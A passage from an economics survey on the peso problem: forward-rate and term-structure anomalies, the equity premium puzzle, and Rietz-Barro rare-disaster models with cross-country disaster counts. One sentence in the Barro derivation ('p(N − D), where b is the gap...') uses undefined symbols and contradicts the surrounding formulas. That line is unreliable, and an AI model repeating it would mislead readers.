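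The higher estimate is for a single currency pair. Kaminsky (1993), in *Is There a Peso Problem?*, fitted a regime-switching model to the dollar and the pound from 1976 to 1987 and found that it could explain about 75% of the bias in both the forward market and surveys of forecasters. The survey result is stronger evidence, because survey answers contain no risk premium that might account for the bias. But the period includes the dollar's large rise and the fall that followed, a pattern that suits a two-regime model unusually well.

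Engel and Hamilton find less support for the peso explanation than Kaminsky does. Their model allows traders to expect a change of regime, but they still reject uncovered interest parity. The two results are compatible, because Kaminsky's model leaves a quarter of the bias unexplained, which may be enough for a formal test to reject parity.

### The Federal Reserve's old policy, 1979 to 1982

Interest rates allow a closer look at what traders expected, because traders remembered the alternative regime. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve stopped targeting interest rates and began targeting non-borrowed reserves, the reserves that banks hold without borrowing from it. Rates rose and became more volatile. The average interest rate on one-month Eurodollar deposits, which are dollar deposits outside the United States, rose from 7.6% in the mid-1970s to 15.3% under the new policy. Commentators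 doubted that the Federal Reserve could withstand the political pressure, and it abandoned the policy in the autumn of 1982.

Lewis (1991), in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, looked for evidence of this doubt in three-month deposit rates. Suppose the one-month rate is 15%, and traders expect it to stay there if the policy lasts and to drop to 9% if the policy ends. If they see a 26% chance of the policy ending within one month and a 45% chance of it ending within two, they expect a rate of 13.4% next month and 12.3% the month after. Averaging these with today's 15% gives a three-month rate of 13.6%, before any premium for risk. As long as the policy continues, a three-month deposit earns about 1.4 percentage points a year less than a one-month deposit renewed each month.

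Traders' forecasts for each regime are unobservable, so Lewis estimated them from weekly foreign interest rates, whose behaviour should not have shifted with American policy. She used the years before and after the episode to represent the old regime. Her first estimates of the probability of a policy change did not link the one-month and two-month probabilities, and some fell below zero or above one. She then assumed that once the Federal Reserve returned to its old policy, it would not reverse itself within two months. This gave a probability of 26% to 29% for a change within one month and 45% to 50% within two. When she let the probability vary over time, it fell to about 4% in the spring of 1980 and reached 48% in the summer of 1981, as interest rates peaked.

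These estimates fit the politics of the time, and the change that traders expected eventually came. But the estimates seem too high for traders' expectations to have been reasonable. If the chance of a change had been 26% every month, the policy would have had about one chance in 50,000 of lasting the 36 months it did. Even at 10% a month, roughly two standard errors lower, its chance of lasting that long would have been about 2%. A probability that was low for most of the period and high in 1981 is more plausible, but then most of the effect must come from a few months when traders were anxious. Traders may have overestimated how likely the Federal Reserve was to give in.

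The estimates also imply that traders demanded a premium of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points for holding three-month deposits, even though expected policy changes lowered the returns on them. The peso effect and the premium move returns in opposite directions here, so overestimating one would lead to overestimating the other. Evans and Lewis (1994) found a similar ambiguity in US Treasury bills. They rejected temporary variation in the risk premium as the sole explanation for excess returns, but either permanent changes in the premium or a rationally expected shift in interest rates could produce the pattern.

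### High interest rates from other countries

Over longer maturities, the puzzle in American interest rates resembles the one in currencies. According to the expectations hypothesis, a long-term interest rate is the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the same period, plus a constant premium. So when long rates are unusually far above short rates, long rates should rise further, and a regression that tests this should have a slope of 1. In monthly data from 1972 to 1996, Bekaert and colleagues found that a wide gap instead preceded a fall in long rates, with American slopes of −2.0 for one-year bonds, −3.1 for three-year bonds and −4.2 for five-year bonds.

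A regime missing from the data could explain this. When short rates rise, investors think a period of very high rates has become more likely, and they push long rates up in advance. If that period does not arrive, long rates come back down. In the early 1980s the five-year American rate reached 15.9%, which implies that investors thought short rates well above 16% quite possible, but the short rate in the data never went above 16.3%.

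Bekaert and colleagues estimated interest-rate regimes from seven countries. In the highest regime, short rates tend towards about 13.4%, and the model implies that a country should spend 14.9% of its time there. Comparing the United States record with that figure is a way to check whether the regime is underrepresented in it.

| | Time in the high-rate regime | Slope for five-year bonds |
|---|---|---|
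| Model or theory | 14.9% | 1 |
| United States | 11% | −4.2 |
| Germany | 10% | −0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 17% | 0.9 |

The United Kingdom supports the explanation, since it had high rates more often than expected and a slope close to 1. Germany fits it less well, because it was in the high-rate regime slightly less often than the United States, yet its slope was much closer to the theoretical value. The American shortfall in high rates is also small, at four percentage points, and Bekaert and colleagues say that the peso problem does not look severe by this measure. But in all nine of their comparisons, slopes were lower after unusually wide gaps between long and short rates than after normal ones. This favours the explanation, because unfulfilled fears of high rates should appear when the gaps are wide.

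To test the idea more strictly, they used the model to simulate 200,000 histories, each about as long as the real one, in which the expectations hypothesis was true. Slopes close to the American ones appeared in 5.8% of the histories for one-year bonds, 1.0% for three-year bonds and 0.15% for five-year bonds. In those histories, the high-rate regime took up only 5%, 3% and 2% of the time, respectively. A shortage of high-rate years could therefore explain the American slopes only if the United States had had far fewer such years than it did. A joint test rejected the expectations hypothesis for all three countries.

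The model came closer to the data when the risk premium on long bonds was allowed to vary a little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.19 percentage points. The premium rises with short rates, so it adds to the effect of a feared regime on long rates. Tests then no longer rejected the model for one-year and three-year bonds taken separately. The model still did not explain the five-year bonds, because news about short rates affects the odds of a regime change mainly in the near future. The peso effect should therefore weaken as maturity lengthens, while the American slopes become more negative.

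The conclusion also became more cautious between versions. Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall's 1997 working paper, *Peso Problem*, called the combined model "largely consistent" with the data from the three countries. The 2001 published version says that the model cannot fully account for the American anomalies.

### Surveys and errors that do not shrink

Jeffrey Frankel and Kenneth Froot found in 1987 that survey respondents had systematically underpredicted the dollar in the early 1980s. Lewis notes that the respondents' errors were generally larger than those in the forward rate, which left none of the forward rate's error for a risk premium to explain. She adds that analysts at the time described the dollar as a safe haven, so it would be odd if investors had wanted a higher return for holding it.

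Froot and Frankel showed in 1989 that forecast errors account for the forward premium puzzle in advanced economies. *Imperfect Exchange Rate Expectations* cites this result and 2021 work by Kalemli-Ozcan and Varela that confirms it for advanced economies but not for emerging ones. The exception is a little surprising because investors most often fear a devaluation in emerging economies. But devaluations also happen more often there, so a sample is less likely to lack them.

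This evidence doesn't show whether the errors were rational or irrational, since an expected event that never occurs in the sample biases survey answers too. A better test is whether the errors shrink over time, as they should when people are learning about a single change. In the first version of Lewis's model, the errors almost disappear by the middle of 1984. The actual errors in forward rates and surveys did not appear to die out over longer periods. Lewis concludes that learning about one past change can't be the only explanation, and suggests that expected future policy changes and risk premiums also contributed.

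Repeated switches can make errors persist indefinitely, as in the two-regime example, so persistent errors do not refute the peso explanation. They do make it harder to test, because a defender can always argue that the record is still too short. Rival theories avoid this problem by assuming that people misjudge the evidence. *Exchange Rate Puzzles and Distorted Beliefs* presents one such theory and finds the distortion strong enough to account for both the forward premium puzzle and delayed overshooting, in which a currency keeps rising for some time after its interest rate has gone up.

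*The Role of Beliefs in Asset Prices* reports that forecasters make systematic, predictable mistakes about interest rates as well as currencies, and that both kinds of mistake follow a similar course. Its evidence suggests that forecasters react too little to news, partly because they have different information. A collapse of the dollar that forecasters thought possible but that never happened would not, on its own, explain their mistakes about interest rates. A change in monetary policy that never happened might, since it would have moved interest rates and the exchange rate together, but it would also have to explain why the mistakes look like a slow response to news that had already arrived.

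## The United States equity premium and the rare-disaster model

The feared event in the studies of currencies and bonds was a change of policy. To explain the return on shares, economists have turned to a much larger event, a collapse in a whole economy's output. The equity premium, which is the average return on shares above that on safe short-term government debt, has been very large in the United States. *The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985) showed that standard theory explains hardly any of it.

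From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned an average of 6.98% a year after inflation, while short-term debt returned 0.80%. The premium was 6.18 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.76, so ordinary luck is an unlikely explanation. By decade, the premium ranged from 0.2 points in 1929–38 to 18.3 points in 1949–58.

Shares should earn some premium, because they tend to lose value when people are already short of money. In standard theory, the size of the premium depends on how much consumption varies and on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike proportional losses of consumption. American consumption per person grew by 1.83% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3.57%. Mehra and Prescott built a model economy with the same average, standard deviation and serial correlation, in which consumption grows by 5.4% in a good year and shrinks by 1.8%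 in a bad one. They tried every level of relative risk aversion up to 10, although most of the estimates they cited were between 1 and 2. The largest premium they found with a safe interest rate between 0% and 4% was 0.35 percentage points.

Higher risk aversion doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises the safe interest rate. The premium in such an economy is roughly relative risk aversion times the variance of consumption growth, so a risk aversion of 10 gives about 1.3 percentage points. But the same number also measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. In a growing economy they expect to be richer later, so they want to borrow against that future income. At a risk aversion of 10, it would take an interest rate of about 12% to stop them, even if they didn't discount the future at all. The puzzle therefore includes a return on safe debt that looks too low, as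 well as a return on shares that looks too high.

Mehra and Prescott tried several changes to the model. Adding more growth states raised the largest premium it could produce to 0.39 percentage points. Giving shareholders a tenth of output and all of its risk added less than 0.1 points. They concluded that the explanation for the premium probably lay in some friction, such as one that keeps people from making trades they would like to make.

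### Rietz's crash and the reply to it

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept the model and added a third state, in which consumption collapses. He argued that high share returns in years without a crash compensated shareholders for the risk of one.

In Rietz's version, a crash can follow any normal year with a small probability, but it never follows another crash. Growth then returns to normal, but after a crash that halves output, the economy needs 38 years of average growth to recover the loss. Rietz adjusted the normal years in each case so that the average, variance and serial correlation of growth still matched the American data with crashes included. This limits how likely a crash can be. If a crash halves output, a probability much above 0.4% a year would produce more variance than the American data have.

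Three of his solutions come close to the actual premium and safe return:

| Output lost in a crash | Probability per year | Relative risk aversion | Safe return | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 8.85 | 0.84% | 6.49 points |
| About 50% | 0.3% | 5.30 | 0.89% | 6.15 points |
| About 98% | 0.1% | 1.04 | 0.87% | 6.12 points |

The model needs less risk aversion when the crash is larger. Rietz compared these crashes with the Great Depression, when American industrial production per person fell to 52% of its 1929 level in three years and consumption per person fell to 78% in four. His mildest crash therefore cuts consumption about as much as the whole Depression did, but in a single year.

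Mehra and Prescott (1988) objected in their reply, *The Equity Risk Premium*, that American consumption had never fallen so far so fast. They also objected to the level of risk aversion required. Of the three crashes, only the 25% one is close to American experience, and it requires risk aversion near 10, the most they had been willing to allow.

Mehra and Prescott's remaining objection concerned interest rates. If people think a disaster has become more likely, they want more safe assets, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should fall. Mehra and Prescott thought that fear of another depression was probably high just after the Second World War and then faded, which should have raised real rates, but rates did not rise significantly. They also argued that the danger of nuclear war must have been greater before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than after it, yet real rates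 had not moved as Rietz's model implied.

### Barro's model

Most economists kept looking for other solutions. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, thought this was because they believed Rietz's crashes were unrealistically large and likely. He looked for falls of at least 15% in output per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century and found 60, which gives a disaster probability of 1.7% a year. The average fall was 29%.

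Output in Barro's model follows the equation

log(output next year) = log(output this year) + g + u + v.

Here g is normal growth and u is ordinary noise with a standard deviation of σ. The last term, v, is zero in most years, but with probability p a disaster strikes and output falls by a fraction b, which varies from one disaster to another. There is no investment, so people consume everything the economy produces. A share is a claim on output, so its value also falls by the fraction b.

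The consumer has relative risk aversion γ, so the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. After consumption falls by a fraction b, an extra dollar is worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much. When γ is 4, the dollar is worth 3.9 times as much after a fall of 29% and 24 times as much after a fall of 55%.

Prices settle where consumers have no reason to buy more of an asset or to sell it. For every asset, this requires

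1 = e^(−ρ) × E[(consumption growth)^(−γ) × return],

where ρ measures impatience, consumption growth is next year's consumption divided by this year's, the return includes the original stake, and E stands for the expected value.

The premium follows from comparing shares with safe debt. Suppose for now that the government never defaults, and leave out ordinary noise. A consumer moves one dollar from safe debt into shares. In years without a disaster, this earns an extra return of x. In a disaster it loses b, at a time when each dollar is worth (1 − b)^(−γ) ordinary dollars. The consumer is indifferent when the gain equals the expected loss at these values. For a small p, this means that

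x = p × b × (1 − b)^(−γ).

This x is the premium that a researcher would measure in a sample without disasters. Over a long record, disasters take back an average of p × b a year, so the true premium is smaller by that amount. Ordinary noise adds γσ² to both, because shares are also worth less in mildly bad years. Averaging over disasters of different sizes gives

true premium = γσ² + p·E{b[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]},
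premium in a disaster-free sample = γσ² + p·E[b(1 − b)^(−γ)],
difference = p·E[b].

Barro's published formulas reduce to these when the probability of default is zero. The premium in a sample without disasters exceeds the true premium by p(N − D), where b is the gap between the two outcomes. The risk-neutral probability of a disaster is p(1 − b)^(−γ), and the premium in a sample without disasters equals the expected loss calculated with that probability. Subtracting the expected loss calculated with the physical probability, p, gives the true premium.

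The safe interest rate comes from the same pricing condition:

safe rate = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p·E[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1].

The last term, which disasters add, lowers the safe rate because people will accept a poor return on an asset that keeps its value in a disaster. Disaster risk can therefore both raise the equity premium and lower the safe rate, which higher risk aversion alone could not do.

### A calibration with small and large disasters

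Let p be 1.7%, γ be 4 and σ be 2%, roughly the spread of growth in rich countries after 1954. Ordinary noise then contributes 4 × 0.02², or 0.16 points, to the premium. If every disaster is a fall of 29%, the disaster term is

0.017 × 0.29 × (0.71^(−4) − 1) = 1.4 points.

This is much better than Mehra and Prescott's 0.35 points, but far short of 6. The average fall is a poor guide, however, because the value of an extra dollar rises so steeply as losses grow. Suppose that ten disasters in every sixty are falls of 55% and the other fifty are falls of 24%. The average is still 29%, but the calculation now gives:

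| Size of fall | Share of disasters | Value of an extra dollar in the disaster | Contribution to the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 50 in 60 | 3.0 | 0.7 points |
| 55% | 10 in 60 | 24.4 | 3.6 points |

The disaster term is now 4.3 points, and the ten worst disasters account for more than four-fifths of it. With Barro's values of 3% for ρ and 2.5% for g, the safe interest rate is 12.7% without disasters and about 3.2% with them.

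Barro's actual disasters are slightly more uneven than this. At the same p and γ, and still without default, they give a disaster term of 5.7 points. About 85% of it comes from the ten largest falls, all in the Second World War, and without them the term would be about 0.9 points. Germany and Greece each lost 64% of output per person, and these two falls contribute more than a third of the 5.7 points.

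The explanation for the American premium therefore depends on whether American investors feared the kind of devastation that other countries suffered. War has not destroyed productive capacity on a large scale in the mainland United States since 1815, except in the Confederacy during the Civil War. Most of the puzzle disappears if investors thought such a war could happen about as often as it had elsewhere, but the model loses most of its predicted premium if they thought their country was safe from one.

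A few extreme falls also make the calculation unstable. Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, fit the sizes of disasters with a power law. The premium is then finite only if risk aversion is below the power law's exponent, which determines how quickly disasters become rarer as their size increases. Near that limit, a small change in either number can change the premium greatly.

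### The part that comes from the sample

In the example with two sizes of disaster, a researcher with a disaster-free sample would measure a premium of about 5.0 points, while the true premium is 4.5 points. The difference is the sampling bias, p·E[b], which is 0.017 × 0.29, or about 0.5 points. Most of the measured premium therefore compensates investors for a real risk, and a record with disasters at their true frequency would still show a large premium.

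For the investor facing one crash in a hundred months, the missing crash mattered more than the risk premium, because a dollar in a crash month was worth only 1.65 times as much as a dollar in an ordinary month. Barro's disasters reduce everyone's consumption at once, so a dollar is worth many times more during a disaster than in normal times. Investors therefore demand compensation far greater than their expected loss from disasters.

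The split depends on risk aversion. These figures use the same two sizes of disaster and leave out ordinary noise:

| Relative risk aversion | True disaster premium | Sampling bias | Bias as a share of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 37% |
| 3 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 20% |
| 4 | 4.3 points | 0.5 points | 10% |
| 5 | 9.3 points | 0.5 points | 5% |

Risk aversion does not affect the bias, because the bias is the average disaster loss missing from the sample. When risk aversion is low, the bias is a larger share of the measured premium, but that premium is then too small to explain the American data. The bias would be large only if disasters were much more frequent, and long samples without one would then be rare.

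Barro also finds that the absence of crashes from the sample has little effect on the size of the premium. He cites the economist John Campbell's remark that Rietz's crashes create a peso problem when the sample doesn't contain them. After allowing for company debt and government default, Barro estimates the bias at 0.4 percentage points.

The record that Mehra and Prescott used does contain a disaster by Barro's definition. American output per person fell by 31% between 1929 and 1933. If the probability of a disaster is 1.7% a year, ninety years should contain about one and a half disasters, so the record is short by only about half a disaster. In the model, this shortfall makes the measured premium too high by about 0.15 percentage points, less than a tenth of its standard error.

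International returns also give no sign of a large bias. Barro compares seven large economies over long periods, starting between 1880 and 1934, with the same seven from 1954 to 2004, when they avoided disasters. The average premium was 7.2 points over the long periods and 7.0 over the calm one. These averages are too noisy to detect a bias of half a point, but a bias of several points should have made the premium in the calm period much higher than the long-run figure. Shares and bills (short-term government debt) each earned between 1.6 and 1.8 points more a year in the calm period. The absence of disasters may have raised both returns by similar amounts, leaving the difference between them almost unchanged.

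Mehra's later review, *The equity premium puzzle*, concludes that the premium is not a reward for bearing risk that investors cannot diversify away. Other possible explanations include limits on borrowing, which may keep young people from buying as many shares as they would like. If Mehra is right, the absence of disasters from the record could still make the measured premium too high, but only by the small amount calculated above.

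### When safe debt is not safe

Government bills have protected their owners in some disasters but not in others. In Barro's data for the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation, while bills gained 7.5%. In the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18.0%. Governments in rich countries seldom defaulted openly, but inflation destroyed much of the value of their debt. West Germany replaced its old currency in 1948 at a rate of ten to one.

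Barro adds a probability q that a disaster brings a partial default, in which bills lose the same fraction b as shares. Shares then do no worse than bills, so investors need no extra return on shares for bearing that risk. The possibility of default therefore multiplies both the disaster term and the sampling bias by 1 − q. Barro sets q at 40%, because he classes 25 of the 60 disasters as wartime collapses in countries directly involved in the fighting. This lowers the disaster term from 5.7 to 3.4 points and gives a total premium of 3.6 points.

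Company debt raises the premium further, since lenders have a fixed claim and shareholders bear most of the risk. With debt worth half as much as equity, the premium rises by half, to 5.4 points. This is close enough to the observed 7 points to make the theory a serious candidate. Barro could match it exactly by raising γ from 4 to 4.3, or p from 1.7% to 2.2%. With γ at 3, the premium is only 2.4 points and the expected return on bills is 6.1%, which is far too high. Barro and Jin say that good estimates of γ do not exist, so the close fit at 4 is weaker evidence than it looks.

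The results also depend on how the model treats the duration of disasters. Barro measures each fall from start to finish but enters it into the model as an instant loss. If he adds the growth that each country would otherwise have had, the average fall rises from 29% to 35%, and the premium before accounting for company debt rises from 3.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Letting disasters last five years brings the premium back to 3.8 points.

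Barro's treatment of default is a more serious weakness. He assumes that default is equally likely in large and small disasters, yet his 25 wartime disasters include the ten worst. If bills lost as much as shares in those 25 disasters and nothing in the other 35, the disaster term would be about 0.5 points instead of 3.4, and company debt would raise the total premium only to about 1 point.

This is an extreme case, since bills did not always do as badly as shares in wartime. In the First World War, shares lost 16.0% a year and bills 9.0%, although Barro had share returns for only three countries. But bills were least likely to be safe in the disasters that matter most for the premium. The model works much better if American investors expected their government's debt to survive a catastrophic war than if they expected inflation like Germany's or Japan's.

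### Interest rates in wartime

Barro also uses default to answer the objection about nuclear war. A greater danger of war raises p, which lowers the expected return on bills, but it probably also raises q, which increases the return investors demand on them. In his calibration, a rise in p from 1.7% to 1.8% lowers the expected return on bills unless q rises from 40% to at least 49%. An episode like the Cuban Missile Crisis could therefore move interest rates in either direction. Barro doubts that the end of World War II made people more afraid of a depression.

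He also presents evidence for the theory. Expected real interest rates in the United States were very low in most major wars, although heavy government borrowing should have raised them. A greater fear of disaster would explain this. By his estimates, the rates fell from 6.3% in 1860 to −6.6% in 1864, from 2.6% in 1914 to −5.7% in 1918, and from 0.6% in 1939 to −6.8% in 1942.

Some of these cases have other explanations. In the Second World War, the Federal Reserve held bill rates down to help the government borrow cheaply, so the low real rate was partly due to policy. The Vietnam War doesn't fit the pattern, and the Great Depression seems to contradict it. Barro's own measure puts the expected real rate between 5.0% and 6.8% from 1931 to 1933, when fear of disaster should have been high. He replies that the measure wrongly assumes people foresaw the fall in prices, and points to commodity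 futures, which stayed well above current prices at the time. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves the theory hard to refute, because nobody can observe p, q or expected inflation directly, and a suitable change in one of them could reconcile the theory with almost any interest rate.

### A disaster probability that changes

With a constant p, the model cannot explain why share prices move so much. The ratio of prices to earnings never changes, so shares are only as volatile as output. In a sample without disasters, the model predicts a standard deviation of 2% for annual share returns. The actual figure for the seven large economies is about 23%.

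Changes in the perceived danger could produce the missing movement in share prices, even if output did not change. Suppose a share's price is its dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. If the gap is 4%, the price is 25 times the dividend, and if the gap widens to 5%, it is 20 times. A lasting increase of one percentage point in the premium would therefore cut the price by a fifth, if the safe rate and dividend growth stayed the same. In the example with two sizes of disaster, a rise in p from 1.7% to 2.1% is enough to increase the premium by that much.

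In Barro's model, however, the safe rate changes with p. When p rises from 1.7% to 2.5%, the premium before company debt rises by 1.6 percentage points, but the expected return on bills falls by 4.2 points. Investors are so eager to save for the feared disaster that they bid up shares too, and the price-earnings ratio climbs from 19.6 to 37.0. Barro calculates that yearly movements in p with a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points would produce roughly the observed volatility of this ratio and match that of real bill returns. But share prices would then rise when people became more afraid, which Equitable Growth's *Flaws in the Rietz-Barro Explanation of the Equity Premium* rejects as an explanation of the high prices of 1929 and 2000.

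The problem comes from using one number, γ, for both the dislike of risk and the dislike of uneven consumption over time. Jessica Wachter's 2013 model separates the two. People can then be quite averse to risk but still fairly willing to move consumption between years, so when a disaster becomes more likely, the safe rate falls less and share prices fall, as one would expect. Xavier Gabaix's 2012 model takes a different approach, letting each asset's expected loss in a disaster vary as well as the odds of a disaster. Investors who come to expect worse losses on shares will pay less for them, even if those odds and the safe rate are unchanged.

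These models can also explain why low share prices, relative to dividends, tend to precede high returns. When p is high, shares are cheap and investors require a larger premium. In the two-size example, the true premium is 2.7 points when p is 1% and 6.5 points when p is 2.5%. If no disaster arrives, a researcher will measure about 3.0 and 7.2 points. Prices therefore appear to predict returns. Of the roughly 4.2-point gap between the measured premiums, 3.8 points are a real change in the reward for risk, and only about 0.4 points come from the missing disasters.

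In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Ursua (2011) also explain volatile share prices by changes in the probability of disaster and in long-run growth. In a survey, Tsai and Wachter describe disaster models as a simple framework that can unify many puzzles about asset prices. This is an advantage over theories that need a separate assumption for each puzzle.

A changing probability is harder to check than a constant one, though. Over sixty years, an annual probability of 1.7% produces one disaster on average and one of 2.5% produces one and a half, so nobody could tell from a single country's history whether investors were right to change their estimate. An economist who infers the probability from share prices cannot use those same prices as evidence that it moved. Independent evidence has to come from another source, such as the prices of options that pay out in a crash.

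## Counting economic disasters across countries

A single country's history gives only a rough estimate of how often disasters strike. By Barro's definition, the United States had one disaster in the twentieth century, the Great Depression. At 95% confidence, one disaster in a hundred years is compatible with any constant rate from 0.03% to 5.6% a year, or from one in about 4,000 years to one in 18.

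Economists can improve the estimate by using data from other countries. If the chance of a disaster is the same in every country, 100 years of data from each of 35 countries are as informative as 3,500 years from one. Barro counted 60 disasters in those 3,500 years, which gives his rate of 1.7% a year. Output fell by at least 30% in 24 of the disasters and by at least 45% in ten.

| Period | Disasters in 20 mostly rich countries | Disasters in 15 Latin American and Asian countries |
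|---|---|---|
| First World War | 8 | 5 |
| Great Depression | 8 | 8 |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 0 |
| Second World War | 10 | 8 |
| After the Second World War | 0 | 11 |

If all 60 disasters were independent, the 95% interval for their rate would run from about 1.3% to 2.2% a year, which is precise enough for most purposes.

### Sixty events or three

The disasters were not independent, since 47 of the 60 belong to three global shocks. When Barro and Ursúa presented a similar but larger count in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), the economist Lawrence Summers questioned the value of including countries whose economies move together in a crisis. He compared it to counting North and South Carolina as separate observations in American data.

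A footnote in Barro gives the alternative of counting three global shocks in a century, a rate of 3% a year. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.6% to 8.8%. Each shock brought disaster to a little under half of the countries, so the risk to any one country from global shocks could be from about 0.3% to 3.9% a year, a 14-fold range. This estimate is much better than one from the American record alone, but far less precise than the interval for 60 independent events suggests.

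Pooling countries hardly helps in estimating how often the largest disasters happen. The ten worst falls, which supply most of the premium in Barro's model, all happened in the Second World War. The pooled data show how much damage such a war does to different countries, but they contain only one such war in a century. That gives the same interval for its frequency as America's own record, 0.03% to 5.6% a year.

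Clustering also affects how much people can infer from a calm period. None of the 20 mostly rich countries had a disaster between 1947 and 2000, excluding the falls in output that followed wartime booms. Their average rate over the century was 1.4% a year. If each country faced an independent risk at that rate, the chance of 54 years without a disaster in any of them would be less than one in a million, and it would be reasonable to conclude that the danger had dropped. If disasters come as global shocks at 3% a year, the chance of 54 years without one is about 20%, so the calm is only weak evidence that the danger has changed.

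### Consumption data and a lower threshold

Barro counted falls in output, but the theory is about consumption, and the two can move in different directions during a war. British consumption per person fell by 17% in each world war while output rose slightly. After the wars, as military spending ended, output fell by 19% up to 1921 and by 15% up to 1947, while consumption hardly changed. Barro had to remove five such falls by hand. Barro and Ursúa collected data on consumer spending, corrected many of the output figures, and lowered the threshold for a disaster to 10%.

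| | Barro, output | Barro and Ursúa, consumption | Barro and Ursúa, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 35 | 24 | 36 |
| Smallest fall counted | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Disasters | 60 | 95 | 152 |
| Average fall | 29% | 22% | 21% |
| Probability per year | 1.7% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Probability of a fall of at least 15% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The probability doubles mainly because the threshold is lower. Barro and Ursúa also divide the number of disasters by the number of normal years, leaving out years when a disaster was already under way, and this raises the probability a little.

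The extra disasters have only a modest effect on the equity premium because most are small. With relative risk aversion of 3.5, the consumption data give a premium of 4.9 percentage points before company debt, close to the 5 points that Barro and Ursúa set out to explain. If they count only falls of at least 40%, eleven disasters remain and the premium is still 3.7 points. If they leave out wars, the premium no longer comes close to 5 points. Robert Hall, in the discussion of the paper, thought even a risk aversion of 3.5 was unreasonably high.

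A few collapses have so much influence that the choice of data matters a great deal. In the output data, Germany's fall of 74% at the end of the Second World War supplies about 1.9 of the 5.7 points of premium that the model predicts. German consumption fell by only 41%, and this episode contributes less than 0.1 points in the consumption data. The largest contribution there comes from Taiwan's fall of 68%, which supplies about 1.4 of the 4.9 points. With either measure, a single country's wartime collapse accounts for roughly a third of the predicted premium on American shares.

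### Whether the countries are alike

Pooling also assumes that every country faces the same probability of disaster, that this probability stays constant, and that the sizes of all disasters come from one distribution. The evidence that countries share the same probability is mixed. In Barro's count, five of the 35 countries had no disaster, close to the roughly six expected if all shared a rate of 1.7% a year. Chile had the most, with five, which is not surprising in a group of this size.

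The consumption data look less uniform. The disaster probability is 2.9% a year in the 17 countries that Barro and Ursúa class as members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and 6.0% in the other seven. With the same risk aversion of 3.5, these rates and the sizes of the disasters in each group imply premiums of 3.8 and 8.5 points. An American investor who thinks the United States resembles the first group should use the lower figure, but explaining the observed premium then requires somewhat higher risk aversion. Barro and Ursúa defend pooling by arguing that the few disasters in America's own record probably reflect luck. They are right that the American record is too short, but this does not show which other countries belong in the pool.

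Olivier Blanchard, who commented on the paper, doubted that the disasters had enough in common to count as draws from the same process. A war at home destroys output and usually lowers share prices, while a war abroad can raise both even as consumption falls. In Germany's hyperinflation of 1923, share prices fell by about 65% after adjusting for inflation, but government bills lost 97%. A disaster of that kind gives investors no reason to demand a higher return on shares than on bills. Blanchard also thought the chances of these events had changed over time, and suggested that a nuclear explosion in the United States had become less likely since the Cold War ended.

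### Missing records of the worst collapses

Governments often stop collecting statistics during the worst crises. Malaysia has consumption and output data from 1900 but none for most of the Second World War. Turkey's data begin in 1923, after the collapse of the Ottoman Empire. An early draft by Barro and Ursúa also mentions the American Civil War, which probably brought a disaster but falls before the study's starting date of 1870.

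A researcher who included Malaysia's surviving figures would count its calm years and miss its worst ones, so the estimated probability would be too low. Barro and Ursúa therefore leave out most countries with gaps of this kind. This removes the calm years too, but may introduce another bias, because the countries with gaps probably suffered more than the rest. Greece, whose consumption fell by 64% during the war, is absent from the main consumption sample because its data start in 1938, and Russia is not in the study at all.

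Guesswork in older data is a subtler problem. Barro's original count used figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who often filled gaps with assumptions. Maddison assumed that Belgian output followed French output in both world wars, drew a smooth line through the Mexican Revolution, and used a straight-line trend for Germany from 1944 to 1946. Barro's 64% fall for Germany came in exactly those years, so one of the most influential numbers in his original calculation came partly from interpolation. The corrected figure is a fall of 74%.

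### Falls that take several years

Barro and Ursúa's disasters last 3.6 years on average, but their model, like Barro's own, treats each one as an instant fall in consumption. This makes disasters look worse for investors than they are. At a risk aversion of 3.5, an extra dollar is worth 2.4 times as much after consumption falls 22%, but only 1.3 times as much after it falls 7%. If consumption falls 7% a year for several years and share prices fall mostly in the first year, investors take most of their losses before an extra dollar has become very valuable to them.

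In a comment published with Barro and Ursúa's paper, George Constantinides objected that they had put a fall in consumption over several years into an equation for one year. The equation that prices assets links consumption growth to returns over the same period. He pointed out that American consumption fell by 6.4%, 3.9%, 9.5% and 2.8% in the four years after 1929, so no single year came close to the total fall of 21%.

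In one of his two calculations, he argued that their 4.9% premium is the reward for 3.6 years, during which shares have historically earned about 21.6% more than safe assets, so disasters explain less than a quarter of the puzzle. But a disaster is also more than three times as likely to begin within 3.6 years as within one, so the predicted premium should grow with the period too. That is why Barro found almost the same annual premium when he let disasters last five years.

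The other calculation is stronger. If disasters reduce consumption by 21.9% on average and have a 28% chance of ending each year, consumption must fall by 7.2% in every disaster year, and 11.6% of all years are disaster years. The premium is then only 0.25 percentage points. Constantinides compared this with the 3.5 points he got by applying the full 21.9% fall to every disaster year. Barro and Ursúa apply it only once per disaster, and with falls of equal size their method gives about 1.1 points. Spreading out the falls therefore removes about three-quarters of the premium rather than over nine-tenths, but that is still a serious loss for the theory.

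### Reweighting the years

Julliard and Ghosh (2012), in *Can rare events explain the equity premium puzzle?*, answer the question in their title with "Probably not." They use a method designed for samples in which disasters may be too rare. An ordinary average gives each of the T years in a record the same weight, 1/T. Julliard and Ghosh let the weights w differ, as if some kinds of year were really more or less common than in the sample. For each level of risk aversion γ, they choose the weights that

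maximise the sum of log(w), subject to
the sum of w × (consumption growth)^(−γ) × (excess return on shares) = 0.

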